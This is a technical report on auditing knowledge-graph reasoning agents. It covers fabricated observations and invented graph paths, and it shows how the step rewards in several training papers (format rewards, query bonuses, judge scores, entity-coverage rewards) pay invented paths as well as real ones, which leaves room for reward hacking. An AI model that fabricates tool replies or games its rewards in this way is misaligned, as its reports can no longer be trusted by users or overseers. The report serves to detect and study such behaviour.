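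A transcript is a poor substitute for the full server log, as one of GraphWalker's sample runs shows. The agent is asked to name the home stadium of the 1946 World Series champions. It finds the St. Louis Cardinals, and the graph returns two stadiums for them, Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium. The model then writes that the query results include "Busch Stadium and Sportsman's Park". None of the replies printed for that run mentions Sportsman's Park. The name may have been in text the paper replaced with an ellipsis, or the model may have supplied it from its training data, since the Cardinals once played there. The server log would show whether the graph returned it.

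### The tests

The auditor first has to decide what counts as a claim about the graph. "The graph shows that Illinois has the capital Springfield" is a claim, while "I should look for the governor of Illinois" is only a plan. Claims are easiest to extract when the agent has to write its path in a fixed format, as Nguyen and colleagues required of their models. Extracting them from free prose may require a language model. A person should then check a sample of the results, because an extraction mistake looks like a fabrication.

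The whole check fits in a few lines:

```
audit(transcript, graph, schema, log):
    for block in reply_blocks(transcript):
        if log has no such reply at that turn:
            report "fabricated observation"

    for path in claimed_paths(transcript):
        for (h, r, t) in path:
            H = entities named h
            T = entities named t
            if H or T is empty:            label "absent entity"
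            else if r is not in schema:    label "absent relation"
            else if graph has no (x, r, y)
                 with x in H and y in T:   label "absent triple"
            else if log has no such triple
                 earlier in the run:       label "unretrieved"
            else:                          label "retrieved"

        if all its triples exist, but no single choice
           of entities joins them end to end:
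            label the path "broken"
```

The first loop compares everything in the transcript that looks like a server reply with what the server sent at that turn, so it catches fabricated observations even when their content is true.

Each claimed triple then gets the first label that fits. On the small graph from the Chicago question, North Illinois fails the name test, and governed_from fails the schema test. The triple (United States, has_capital, Springfield) passes both tests and fails only when the program looks up the complete triple.

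The retrieval test separates what the agent found from what the model supplied on its own, so the order of events matters. If the model writes that Springfield is the capital before it queries has_capital, the statement was a guess, even though the log later contains the triple.

A path can also fail even when every triple in it is real and retrieved. Suppose an agent looks up Chicago's county and, separately, the capital of Illinois, then presents (Chicago, located_in_county, Cook County) and (Illinois, has_capital, Springfield) as a path from Chicago to Springfield. Nothing in the path connects Cook County to Illinois, so it fails the continuity test. Li, Zhang and colleagues use the term "well-formed chain" for a sequence of interrelated facts in *Decoding on Graphs*.

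The program should test continuity on entity identifiers, because different entities can share a name. For example, a larger graph might contain the triples (Illinois, capital, Springfield) and (Springfield, located in, Hampden County). The second Springfield is in Massachusetts, but a program that compares only names would accept the two triples as a continuous path.

None of these tests catches a spurious path, since all its triples exist and join up.

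### From labels to rates

The following numbers are invented for illustration. An auditor extracts 240 triples from a batch of trajectories, and the program labels them like this:

| Label | Triples | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Absent entity | 12 | 5% |
| Absent relation | 18 | 7.5% |
| Absent triple | 30 | 12.5% |
| Unretrieved | 30 | 12.5% |
| Retrieved | 150 | 62.5% |

The nonexistent share in the table is (12 + 18 + 30) / 240 = 25%. The share that exists but that no query returned is 30 / 240 = 12.5%. It's better to report these separately than to combine them into 37.5%, because they need different fixes. The model made false claims about the graph in the first group, while in the second it made correct claims that it hadn't looked up. A program that checked only whether the names exist would find just 30 of the 60 nonexistent triples.

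The share of fabricated paths is usually higher than the share of nonexistent triples, because one bad step is enough to make a path fabricated. If each step has a probability $p$ of being invented, independently of the others, the probability that a path of $k$ steps has at least one invented step is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.05$, about 18.5% of four-step paths are fabricated ($1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.185$), compared with 9.75% of two-step paths and 22.6% of five-step paths.

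Steps are probably not independent, though. When a model invents an entity in the middle of a path, such as North Illinois, it usually creates two nonexistent triples, one leading in and one leading out. If invented steps cluster in this way, fewer paths are affected. Suppose the 240 triples form 60 four-step paths. The 60 nonexistent triples could fill 15 paths or occur once in every path, so the share of fabricated paths could be anything from 25% to 100%, while the formula gives 68%. An auditor should therefore count the fabricated paths directly.

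The existence tests also can't show whether the agent found enough evidence. An auditor can check this with evidence coverage, the share of the triples needed to support an answer that appear in the agent's query results. An agent that looks up Chicago's state but not the capital of Illinois has 50% coverage on the Chicago question, even if it answers correctly.

### False alarms

An audit can wrongly label a claim as fabricated when the agent quoted the graph correctly, or when it knew a fact that the full graph contains. Mismatched names are a common cause, as when the graph stores "United States of America" and the model writes "the US". GraphWalker's server looks for an entity whose English name matches exactly, then for a match that ignores capitalization. This works for an agent that copies names from earlier replies. An auditor who uses the same function on free prose will get false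 alarms for many abbreviations and nicknames, so the audit should also search the graph's stored aliases.

If several entities match, the GraphWalker server picks the one with the most types. An auditor should keep every matching entity. Otherwise, the program might look up a claim about the capital of Illinois under a different Springfield.

Matching errors can be common enough to distort a result. Sui, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, present OKGQA, a set of open-ended questions that they generated from entities in DBpedia, a public graph drawn from Wikipedia. Even so, they could find only 92% of the questions' entities in DBpedia. If name matching fails as often in an audit, a reported absent-entity rate of 8% could be due entirely to false alarms.

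Inverse relations can cause a strict comparison to flag a supported claim. One GraphWalker sample run returns both (St. Louis Cardinals, sports.sports_team.arena_stadium, Busch Stadium) and (Busch Stadium, sports.sports_facility.teams, St. Louis Cardinals), which link the same team to the same stadium. If the agent had retrieved only one and then claimed the other, a strict comparison would label the claim unretrieved. In a graph that stores only one direction, the label would be "absent relation" or "absent triple". A list of inverse pairs solves this, but the program must still check direction, because reversing (Illinois, has_capital, Springfield) gives the false triple (Springfield, has_capital, Illinois).

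Freebase also has intermediate nodes, called compound value types or CVTs, for facts with more than two parts. A marriage has two spouses and a date, for instance, so Freebase connects each spouse to a nameless node for the marriage. The route from Barack Obama to Michelle Obama therefore takes two triples:

- (Barack Obama, people.person.spouse_s, marriage node)
- (marriage node, people.marriage.spouse, Michelle Obama)

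GraphWalker's server flattens this structure by leaving out the node and joining the two relation names into one long name. The model then receives a single triple that Freebase doesn't store, with a relation name that isn't in the schema. Even if the model copies that triple exactly, a naive audit will label it "absent relation", so the audit program has to apply the same flattening rule as the server.

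Questions with more than one starting point can cause false alarms in the continuity test. "What film about the Korean War was written by Ring Lardner, Jr.?" needs a path from the Korean War to *MASH* and another from Lardner to *MASH*. If the extraction program puts both triples in one list, the audit finds a break between them. Treating them as two paths that end at the same entity fixes this. In the test set that Xu and colleagues built, 1,030 of the 1,766 questions combine several paths.

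The auditor also needs the copy of the graph that the agent used. Wikidata changes constantly, so an editor may delete or correct a triple between the run and the audit. An agent that quoted the older version accurately will then look as if it invented the triple. Freebase no longer changes, but researchers use copies of it that differ greatly in size.

Per-question subgraphs make this much worse. For each OKGQA question, Sui and colleagues collected all triples within two steps of the entities in the question, 8,213 on average. They then scored the nodes with a random-walk method and removed those that seemed irrelevant, which left the model with 152 triples, less than 2% of the neighbourhood. If the model recalls one of the removed triples, a lookup in the subgraph won't find it, even though DBpedia contains it.

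A triple that the agent couldn't have got from its queries may still be in DBpedia, so it would be misleading to say that DBpedia lacks it. The best solution is to look up every absent triple again in the full graph and report those found there as a separate category.

### Misses

The existence test passes any triple the model recalls from memory if that triple is in the graph. On questions about famous people and places, such triples could be a large share of what the model makes up. Only the retrieval test catches them, and it has to check complete triples to do so.

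A weaker version checks only whether the answer appears somewhere in the replies. Xu and colleagues use this as one of two filters for training runs. It can pass an unsupported answer, as another of their sample runs on the World Series question shows. In that run, the agent, at an earlier stage of training, learns that the Cardinals won and that the games took place at Fenway Park and Sportsman's Park. It writes that Sportsman's Park is in St. Louis, which no printed reply confirms, and gives it as the team's home stadium. The answer passes this filter because the name appears in a reply, but that reply shows only that a World Series game took place there. The run fails the other filter because the official answer is Busch Stadium. The agent never looked up the team's stadium, so its evidence coverage is one triple out of two.

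Xu and colleagues also report a "retrieval rate", the share of questions for which the official answer appears in the replies. This rate has the same limitation, since the right name can appear in an irrelevant triple.

The most serious misses occur when the auditor rebuilds the log from the model's transcript. Suppose the model writes a reply marker followed by "Springfield" without sending a query. A program that collects everything between reply markers will record "Springfield" as evidence. The existence test then passes because the graph contains (Illinois, has_capital, Springfield), and the retrieval test passes because the invented reply is now in the log.

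Approximate matching can also let invented relations through. When Nguyen and colleagues matched sentences of a model's reasoning to Freebase triples, they gave each pair the score

$$\tilde{\tau} = \frac{\tau + \epsilon_h + \epsilon_t}{3}.$$

Here $\tau$ measures how similar the sentence and the triple are in meaning, computed with a language model that turns text into vectors. The other two terms measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the names of the head and tail match the sentence. A step counted as a factual error if its score was below 0.7.

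If both names match perfectly, the score is $(\tau + 2)/3$, which is at least 0.7 whenever $\tau$ is at least 0.1. "Springfield is the largest city in Illinois" contains both names from (Springfield, located_in_state, Illinois), so it would almost certainly pass, although the triple has no information about size. This follows from the formula, and Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how often it happened. It may have been rare, since their software's results matched human reviewers' judgments well overall. Still, an auditor looking for invented relations should look up the relation itself.

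### Published measurements

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) includes an error analysis of RoG, which plans with relations before it retrieves anything. In that analysis, 67% of RoG's reasoning paths were faithful, 18% were invalid because of a format error, and 15% because of a relation error. By contrast, the abstract of *Reasoning on Graphs* describes RoG's plans as "faithful" and "grounded by KGs".

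RoG does not necessarily fabricate a third of its paths, because a format error may just be a badly written path. The 15% with relation errors are closer to fabrication, but these errors are presumably in plans, and a plan with a nonexistent relation retrieves nothing.

It is also unclear what the 67% measures, because *FiDeLiS* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the same number as a share of reasoning steps, not of paths. If 67% of steps are valid and errors are independent, only about 45% of two-step plans are valid.

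*Graph-constrained Reasoning* tested its model without the token restriction, and fewer than half of the correct CWQ answers had a path that exists in the graph. This result is closer to a rate of fabricated paths, because the model was writing complete paths with entities in them. But the model had been trained for a system that blocks invalid paths, so it may have been unusually dependent on the restriction.

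The reasoning score in the chain-of-thought study by Nguyen and colleagues (2024) can't be converted into a fabrication rate either. It is an F1 score that also falls when models decline to answer or ignore the required format. Suppose a model gives 40 faithful paths and 40 unfaithful ones, and declines to answer 20 questions. Its precision is 40/80 and its recall is 40/100, so its F1 score is about 44%, even though half of the paths it wrote were faithful. The study also provides little evidence about long paths on CWQ, because 1,386 of the 1,421 questions took two hops.

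OKGQA has more recent data, from late 2024 and early 2025. Its questions need paragraph-length answers, such as "Why did Nixon choose to resign from the presidency in 1974?" Sui and colleagues split each answer into small factual statements and checked them with two existing methods. FActScore checks each statement against Wikipedia, while SAFE has a language model search Google for evidence. The table shows the share of statements in GPT-4o's answers that counted as supported under each method.

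| What GPT-4o received | SAFE (Google) | FActScore (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 82.5% | 55.3% |
| The question, with step-by-step reasoning and several attempts | 79.0% | 53.2% |
| Wikipedia passages | 87.4% | 69.5% |
| Triples from DBpedia | 89.2% | 72.5% |
| Paths from DBpedia | 90.2% | 75.6% |
| A connected subgraph from DBpedia | 90.8% | 75.3% |

Data from the graph clearly made the answers more accurate, including those from all four of the smaller models that Sui and colleagues tested. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step without outside information slightly lowered both scores.

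But these scores don't measure fabricated paths, because neither method checks DBpedia. When GPT-4o received paths, 24.4% of its statements were unsupported in the Wikipedia check, but only 9.8% were in the Google check. Both methods checked the same answers, so the gap must come from the methods. Some of the unsupported statements could be in DBpedia, and some of the supported ones could come from GPT-4o's training data instead of the paths.

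In a variant of the benchmark, Sui and colleagues damaged the graph by deleting edges, redirecting them or changing their relations. When half of the edges were altered, models that received triples or paths did worse than models that reasoned without the graph. A model that accurately copies a damaged edge passes a graph lookup but fails the Wikipedia check, while a model that ignores the edge and answers from memory may fail the lookup and pass the Wikipedia check. An improvement in factual accuracy therefore can't replace checking the path against the graph.

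GraphWalker, from 2026, reports answer accuracy, retrieval rate, the number of queries and how often the agent recovers from a bad query, but not the share of claimed triples that exist in the graph. The published rates therefore come mostly from models released in 2023 and 2024, and current models may fabricate more or less often.

### Lookup or a language-model judge

An auditor can also ask a language model whether the path is valid. Under GraphWalker's rubric for path quality, for example, the judge is given a question and a path and scores the path from 0 to 10. A 10 means that the path is complete and direct and that all its relations are valid. A 4 or 5 allows "some invalid relations", and a 0 means that there is no usable chain.

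The judge has no access to the graph, so it can only assess whether a path looks plausible. One example path in the prompt goes from Emap International Limited to its founder, Richard Winfrey, then to his birthplace, Long Sutton in Lincolnshire. The path would look equally plausible if Long Sutton were replaced with Spalding, another town in Lincolnshire. The judge could catch this error only with prior knowledge of Winfrey's birthplace, whereas a graph lookup would catch it immediately.

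In GraphWalker this isn't a flaw, because the software creates the paths by walking through Freebase at random, so they are real from the start. A language model then writes a question for each path, and the judge (GPT-4o-mini) only filters out poor path-question pairs. It scores path quality, how well the question fits the path, and how clear the question is. Xu and colleagues discard any pair with an average below 9, so a path with a quality score of only 7 can still get through if the other two scores are 10.

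Without the filter, an agent trained only on example runs answered 46.2% of CWQ questions correctly instead of 68.3%, and its WebQSP score was 55.6% instead of 82.0%. A lookup could not have replaced the filter, because every path in the unfiltered data would have passed.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how well models can recognise invalid paths without a graph. They took valid paths from CWQ and made each one invalid by replacing entities at random, shuffling the triples, or substituting a path from another question. They gave each model the question, the answer and a path, and asked whether the path was valid. With a simple instruction, accuracy ranged from 74.8% for the smaller Qwen model to 92.8% for Vicuna, and ChatGPT reached 89.9%.

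Those numbers probably overstate the judges' accuracy, because a random replacement often produces nonsense, while an agent tends to invent something plausible. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. Mistral's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 56.9% when the prompt included worked examples, and LLaMA2-Chat's fell from 78.0% to 47.8% when the examples also showed step-by-step reasoning. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may be more consistent, but they would still have to guess about facts they haven't learned.

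A fairly accurate judge can greatly overestimate the fabrication rate when fabrication is rare. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 90% of real triples and 90% of invented ones. In the example with 240 triples, it would flag 54 of the 60 invented triples and 18 of the 180 real ones, for an estimated rate of 30%, fairly close to the true 25%. But if only 20 of 1,000 triples were invented, it would flag 18 of those and 98 real ones. The estimated rate would be 11.6% instead of 2%, and most of the flagged triples would be real.

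Agreement between language-model judges doesn't show that their verdicts are correct, because models that learned from similar text can share the same mistakes. Sui and colleagues had three language models evaluate answers to 100 OKGQA questions. The models agreed well on both factuality measures, with Cohen's kappa between 0.70 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The study also compared the judges with human ratings for qualities such as relevance and comprehensiveness, but not for factuality.

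A lookup is therefore the better way to check whether a triple exists and whether the agent retrieved it. A judge is more useful for checking claims in free prose and for deciding whether a real path answers the question. If the judge is given the triples that the lookup confirmed, it doesn't have to rely on its memory for the facts. On the World Series question, for example, those triples would show that the agent had retrieved the location of a game but never the team's home stadium.

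## Which step rewards an invented path can earn

A training reward automatically checks every attempt. If it doesn't check whether a triple exists, the model can invent triples without penalty. Most of the step rewards below score only the model's text, without using the server's records.

One attempt at the Chicago question can test all the step rewards. The agent sends no query, writes "Chicago, largest_city_of, Illinois; Illinois, seat_of_government, Springfield" and answers Springfield. Both statements are true, but the small graph has neither relation, so it contains neither triple and the path is fabricated. In the table, the gold path is the one that researchers treat as correct for the question, here Chicago → located_in_state → Illinois → has_capital → Springfield.

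| Step reward | What the scorer reads | Can the test attempt collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct format | The model's text | Yes, unless the format requires a query |
| Successful execution | The server's replies | Only if the agent adds a working query, which can be irrelevant |
| Bonus per query | The number of queries | Only if the agent adds queries, which can be irrelevant |
| A judge's score of the reasoning | The model's text and any replies in it | Probably, since the statements are true |
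| Share of gold triples stated | The model's text | No, but other invented paths can |
| Share of gold entities named | The model's text | Yes, in full |
| Share of gold entities named, if the answer is right | The model's text and its answer | Yes, in full |
| Learned step score | The text of the path | It depends on what the scorer has learned |

These entries come from reading the reward formulas. They show what reward a model would get for writing an invented path, but they are not evidence that trained agents learn to write such paths.

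### Format, execution and query bonuses

Wang and Yu (2026), in *KG-Hopper*, train an agent with four rewards, which they simply add up:

$$R = R_{\text{search}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{reason}} + R_{\text{answer}}.$$

The model searches the graph by writing an entity's name between two markers. The software picks the relations that seem relevant and adds the matching triples to the text. The model never names a relation in a query, so it can't query an invented one.

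The format reward is 0.5 if the markers for reasoning, searching and answering all appear in the right places, and 0 otherwise. The test attempt gets 0 because it doesn't include a search. Adding one search for Cook County would earn it 0.5, whatever the model writes afterwards.

In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) tried a looser format reward while training a model to answer medical questions. Half the score was for writing about 20 or more characters of reasoning, 30% for using words such as "first" and "therefore", and 20% for using numbered lists. The test attempt could earn all of it with a few extra words. They report that this reward often led to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task better. They don't give the rate, or say whether the hacked reasoning contained invented facts.

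An execution reward uses the server's replies. For an attempt with $n$ queries, a simple version is

$$R_{\text{exec}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{query } t \text{ ran and returned a result}],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. KG-R1's rewards for single turns include a term of this sort. An agent that queries governed_from gets an error and loses the reward, so this does discourage invented relations in queries. But it has no effect on what the agent claims afterwards. The agent can look up Chicago's county, collect full marks for a working query, and then write the test path. If the reward program looks for replies in the transcript instead of the server's log, a fabricated observation can collect the reward too.

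KG-Hopper's search reward doesn't depend on the reply at all. For $n$ searches it is

$$R_{\text{search}} = \min(0.5\,n,\ 0.8).$$

The first search earns a reward of 0.5, the second 0.3 and any further ones nothing. Wang and Yu set this cap so that the model wouldn't search just to collect rewards, but two pointless searches still earn as much as two useful ones.

The test attempt earns 1.3 points less in combined search and format rewards than an attempt that searched twice, so the agent has a real incentive to use the graph. But it can search for Cook County twice, recover all 1.3 points, and still write the same path.

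This bonus also has little effect on accuracy. When Wang and Yu removed the search reward, accuracy changed by less than one point on each of their eight question sets, and on one set it rose. Removing the format reward changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

### A judge's score of the reasoning

The third part of KG-Hopper's reward is a score between 0 and 1 from another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, which reads the whole reasoning block and judges how sound the reasoning is. That block includes the graph's replies, so the judge could detect that none of them mentions seat_of_government. But it can't see the graph or the server's log, so it can't tell a reply the server sent from one the model wrote. Both statements in the test attempt are also true, so a judge that gets basic geography right is unlikely to mark them down.

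KG-Hopper also allows the model to use its own knowledge when the graph lacks a fact. In the paper's opening example, the question is about the official flower of the area affected by Tropical Storm Fabio, and the graph has no entry for the answer, yellow hibiscus. Wang and Yu present their agent's ability to handle such gaps as a strength, but none of the four formulas requires the model to identify which facts came from memory.

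Removing the judge's score lowered accuracy on CWQ from 61.07% to 57.94% and on WebQSP from 83.20% to 80.50%. In Wang and Yu's table, removing the answer reward caused a larger drop on all eight question sets, including 9.11 points on CWQ, although they write that removing the judge's score caused the largest drop on most of them. The judge probably helps the agent find right answers, but these figures don't show whether it makes the agent invent fewer paths.

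In another experiment, training used no official answers. GPT-4o worked out its own answer to each question and compared the agent's answer with it. Accuracy on CWQ fell to 53.49%. An invented path could then earn the answer reward for a wrong answer if GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer.

### Gold triples stated in the text

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore-on-Graph*, put part of the graph into the prompt. Their model reads triples from the prompt and sends no queries, so there is no log to check. The model first learns from worked examples, then trains with a reward for right answers, and finally trains with an added path reward:

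$$R_{\text{path}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(s,r,o)\in T} \mathbf{1}[s,\ r \text{ and } o \text{ all appear in the reasoning}].$$

$T$ is the set of gold triples. If the question set doesn't supply them, software searches for paths between the question's entities and the answer, and a language model discards those that don't fit the question. This filtering should remove many spurious paths.

The test attempt gets no reward here, because its text contains neither located_in_state nor has_capital. This condition is hard to meet on Freebase, because a model is unlikely to guess a name like sports.sports_team.championships, although it may have memorised some of them.

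However, the formula only checks that the three strings appear somewhere in the reasoning. They don't have to be next to each other or in the right order. Consider this path:

Springfield → located_in_state → Chicago → has_capital → Illinois

Neither triple in the path is in the graph, but the path contains every string from both gold triples, so it scores 2/2. A path with an invented entity can also score 2/2. Chicago → located_in_state → North Illinois → has_capital → Springfield does so because "North Illinois" contains "Illinois".

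The formula also doesn't penalize extra triples, so a model can state the gold path, add any number of invented facts, and still earn full marks. It could even earn full marks without fabricating anything or doing any reasoning, by copying every triple from the prompt into its reasoning text.

There is some evidence that the model did not learn to pad its text in this way. Yan and colleagues found that the path reward reduced the average output length from 2,067 to 1,528 on CWQ and from 926 to 851 on WebQSP. Listing triples to collect the reward should have made outputs longer.

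They also measured the share of gold triples the model found on CWQ, which was 61.5% after the worked examples, 68.9% after training on right answers, and 72.3% with the path reward. The answer reward raised this share by 7.4 points and the path reward by another 3.4, although only the path reward directly credits gold triples. This share doesn't show how many of the other triples in the reasoning were real.

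With the path reward, the share of questions with a correct answer rose modestly, from 81.5% to 82.6% on CWQ and from 90.2% to 92.8% on WebQSP. In the same paper's main results, the version built on Llama-3.1-8B scores 86.6% on CWQ and the one built on Qwen2.5-7B scores 82.7%, so the one-point gain on CWQ is hard to interpret.

As in KG-Hopper, the instructions allow the model to fill gaps from its own knowledge. One sample question asks for a country that imports from Japan and has the ISO number 736. The triples in the prompt had no relation for ISO numbers, but the model still gave the correct official answer, "Sudan". Yan and colleagues count this as a success, although nothing in the graph confirms the answer.

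### Entity names from the gold path

The main reward in Kansal and Jha's study counts words. Their scorer collects the set of words in the model's reasoning and the set of words that stand for entities on the gold path. Coverage is the share of the path's words that the reasoning contains:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\text{words in the reasoning} \cap \text{words on the gold path}|}{|\text{words on the gold path}|}.$$

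The entity words on the gold path for the Chicago question are Chicago, Illinois and Springfield. The test attempt contains all three, so its coverage is 3/3. Relations and the links between entities don't count toward coverage.

The path reward is

$$R_{\text{path}} = \min\big(1.2 \cdot \text{coverage} + 0.3 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{at least two words match}],\ 1.5\big),$$

which the scorer then reduces if the text is repetitive. A right answer adds 0.1 and a wrong one subtracts 1. The test attempt therefore gets 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.6, exactly as much as an attempt that follows the real path.

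Kansal and Jha added the two-word condition to discourage trivial matches. But in the Chicago question, the first word comes from the question and the last is the answer, so an attempt can meet the condition by writing "Chicago: Springfield". The paper describes the condition as two distinct entities, but the formula counts words. If the scorer follows the formula, naming Cook County alone would meet the condition on a question whose gold path includes it.

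The repetition penalty has a different purpose. The scorer uses a set of words, so writing "Illinois" 20 times gives the same coverage as writing it once. Naming many different entities raises coverage, and the penalty doesn't discourage that.

Wrong answers can also earn a positive reward. If a model names all three entities and then answers "United States", it gets 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. A right answer whose reasoning names none of them gets 0.1.

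A sample answer from the trained model shows that a right answer can have little connection to its gold path. The question is about a 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, and the gold path runs through brain neoplasms and the drug hydroxycarbamide. The model's reasoning mentions neither, yet it reaches the right answer. It also claims that a 17-year-old is "not yet of childbearing age", which is false. The reward has no term for false statements, so this one would not have lowered the reward in training.

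The paper's appendix describes the reward differently, with the program extracting triples from the reasoning and checking them against the gold path. If the training code does that, the test attempt would get no path reward, because neither of its triples is on the gold path. Anyone who reuses this method should check which version the code implements.

Kansal and Jha compared several rewards on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from worked examples:

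| Reward | Accuracy on medical questions |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.86% |
| Path words only | 79.29% |
| Right answers only | 79.46% |
| Right answers, with a penalty for wrong ones | 79.54% |
| Path words and right answers | 68.03% |
| Path words and right answers, with a penalty for wrong ones | 82.20% |
| Path words, right answers, similarity to an expert's reasoning, and format | 55.21% |

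The best combination gained 11.3 points, and the answer reward with a penalty gained 8.7 without any path reward. The path reward seems to add about 2.7 points, but the results are erratic. Rewarding path words or right answers alone gave about 79% in each case, while rewarding both gave only 68%. The paper gives one figure for each reward, so luck in individual training runs may explain part of the pattern. Kansal and Jha suggest conflicting training signals or reward hacking as reasons for the collapse to 55.21%, but tested neither.

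Without the worked examples, the path reward did worse than the plain answer reward at all three training sizes. At 24,660 questions, for instance, accuracy was 68.41% with the path reward and 70.18% without it.

### Overlap that counts only if the answer is right

Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, adapted this reward for a graph extracted from a neuroscience textbook. They changed it so that the path reward is 0 whenever the answer is wrong. If the answer is right, it is

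$$R_{\text{path}} = \min\big((0.8 \cdot \text{coverage} + 0.3 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{at least two matches}]) \cdot \rho,\ 0.8\big),$$

where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as the text becomes more repetitive. A right answer adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts 1.

The correct-answer condition fixes the problem with wrong answers. A model that names Chicago, Illinois and Springfield and then answers "United States" now gets −1 instead of 0.5. But the test attempt gives the right answer, so it meets the condition and gets 1.8, the same as the real path.

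Very long outputs lose up to one point. According to Stephen and Jha, models commonly lengthen their answers until they happen to mention words from the path. The length penalty targets the long lists of entities that a repetition penalty misses. It has no effect on the test attempt because that attempt is shorter than most honest ones.

The cap of 0.8 keeps the answer more important than the path, as intended, but it also lets a model earn the whole path reward without naming the middle entity of a two-hop path. Stephen and Jha used two-hop questions in this stage of training, and a two-hop path has three entities. If the model names only the first and last, without repetition, the formula gives 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.3 = 0.83, which is already above the cap.

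The next table applies three of these rewards to five attempts that all answer Springfield, including the three fabricated paths from the start of the report. It assumes that no attempt is penalized for repetition or length and that the scorers match single words.

| Path in the reasoning | Gold triples stated (Yan and colleagues) | Total reward (Kansal and Jha) | Total reward (Stephen and Jha) |
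|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago → located_in_state → Illinois → has_capital → Springfield (real) | 2/2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Chicago → largest_city_of → Illinois → seat_of_government → Springfield | 0/2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Chicago → located_in_state → North Illinois → has_capital → Springfield | 2/2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Chicago → located_in_state → Illinois → located_in_country → United States → has_capital → Springfield | 2/2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
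| Chicago → governed_from → Springfield | 0/2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

None of the three scores separates the real path from all four invented ones, but matching whole triples in order would on this question.

Fonseka and Jha (2026), in *Repair Before Reinforce*, also reward right answers and alignment with a graph path, but they first try to fix what the model doesn't know. They built graphs about two diseases, gastroparesis and diabetes, and trained a model on questions generated from them. They then looked for one-hop questions the model still got wrong, trained it further on examples aimed at those failures, and removed or set aside triples that seemed faulty. Afterward, the model answered every remaining one-hop validation question correctly, partly because questions had been removed along with the faulty triples.

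Reinforcement learning gave larger and more stable gains on longer questions when it started from a repaired model. A model that has learned more single facts may also invent fewer, but these results measure accuracy and don't test that. The repair also doesn't change what the later training rewards.

### The invented path under GRPO

GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same question. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that a right answer earns 1 plus its coverage, and a wrong answer earns 0. Four attempts at the Chicago question could then score as follows:

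| Attempt | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the real path with queries | Springfield | 1 + 3/3 = 2 | +1 |
| Sends no query and invents the path | Springfield | 1 + 3/3 = 2 | +1 |
| Stops at the country | United States | 0 | −1 |
| Stops at the county | Cook County | 0 | −1 |

The average reward is 1, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training reinforces the invented path as strongly as the real one. The advantage applies to all the text the model wrote in an attempt, including largest_city_of and seat_of_government.

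Stephen and Jha's actual formula gives the same result. The four rewards are 1.8, 1.8, −1 and −1, with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Stephen and Jha subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1.

In the earlier example, a reward for the answer alone gave each of the two right attempts an advantage of +0.5. Adding coverage raises both advantages to +1, so it doesn't separate the real path from the invented one. Counting coverage only when the answer is correct doesn't separate them either, because that condition changes only the scores of wrong attempts. Without it, the attempt that answered "United States" would score 2/3 for naming Chicago and Illinois, the one that answered "Cook County" would score 1/3 for naming Chicago, and both right attempts would have an advantage of +0.75.

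When invented and real paths earn equal advantages, the reward favors neither. Which kind becomes more common may then depend on how often the model writes each to begin with.

An invented path can earn more reward than a real one because of wording. Kansal and Jha generated only two attempts per question. Suppose one is grounded but writes "IL" instead of "Illinois", and the other is invented. The grounded attempt's coverage falls to 2/3 and its total reward to 1.2, while the invented attempt still gets 1.6. Subtracting the average of 1.4 and dividing by the standard deviation gives the grounded attempt an advantage of −1 and the invented one +1. Training would then push the model away from the real path. How often this happens depends on how well the scorer handles abbreviations and synonyms.

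### What the studies measured

These calculations don't show what a trained model does. An agent may never come across the invented path in training, or it may learn to query the graph because that leads to right answers more reliably. To find out, researchers would have to run an existence check on an agent's paths before and after training with each reward.

The main results of the studies above are about accuracy. KG-Hopper, *Explore-on-Graph* and Kansal and Jha include ablations that remove or exchange rewards one at a time, but none of these ablations report how many generated triples were absent from the graph. Kansal and Jha describe reward hacking in their format and similarity rewards. Reward hacking also occurred in the KG-R1 experiments, where the agent could query a graph.

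The closest figure to a fabrication rate comes from how Stephen and Jha built their graph. A language model extracted triples from the textbook, and two other models checked them, rejecting 1,843 (23%) of an initial batch of 8,000. This figure can't be used to estimate how often an agent invents a path, because it measures errors in reading a text, as judged by two models, and the paper describes no human check of those judgments.

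The Princeton models (those of Kansal, Stephen, Fonseka and Jha) also differ from an agent because they answer multiple-choice questions from memory. They have no graph to query, and their reasoning isn't presented as a quotation from one. A false step in that reasoning is an error but not a fabricated path in the sense used here. The risk arises when a developer uses such a reward for an agent whose output is presented as a report of what the graph contains.

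### Learned step scorers

Researchers can train a model to score each step, rather than write a formula for matching words. If a program averages the scores, good steps can make up for a bad one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this "risk compensation" in *SCPRM*.

Suppose a scorer gives an invented first step 0.2 and two real steps after it 0.95 each. The path's average is 0.70, so it ranks above a real path whose three steps each score 0.65. Multiplying the scores reverses the order, because 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.18, while 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65 is about 0.27.

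SCPRM uses multiplication. It estimates the risk $p_t$ that step $t$ is wrong, given the question and all the steps so far, and multiplies the probabilities that each step is safe. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

$$F_k = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \log(1-p_t) + \log w_k.$$

No term in the sum is ever positive, so a later step can't make up for an earlier one.

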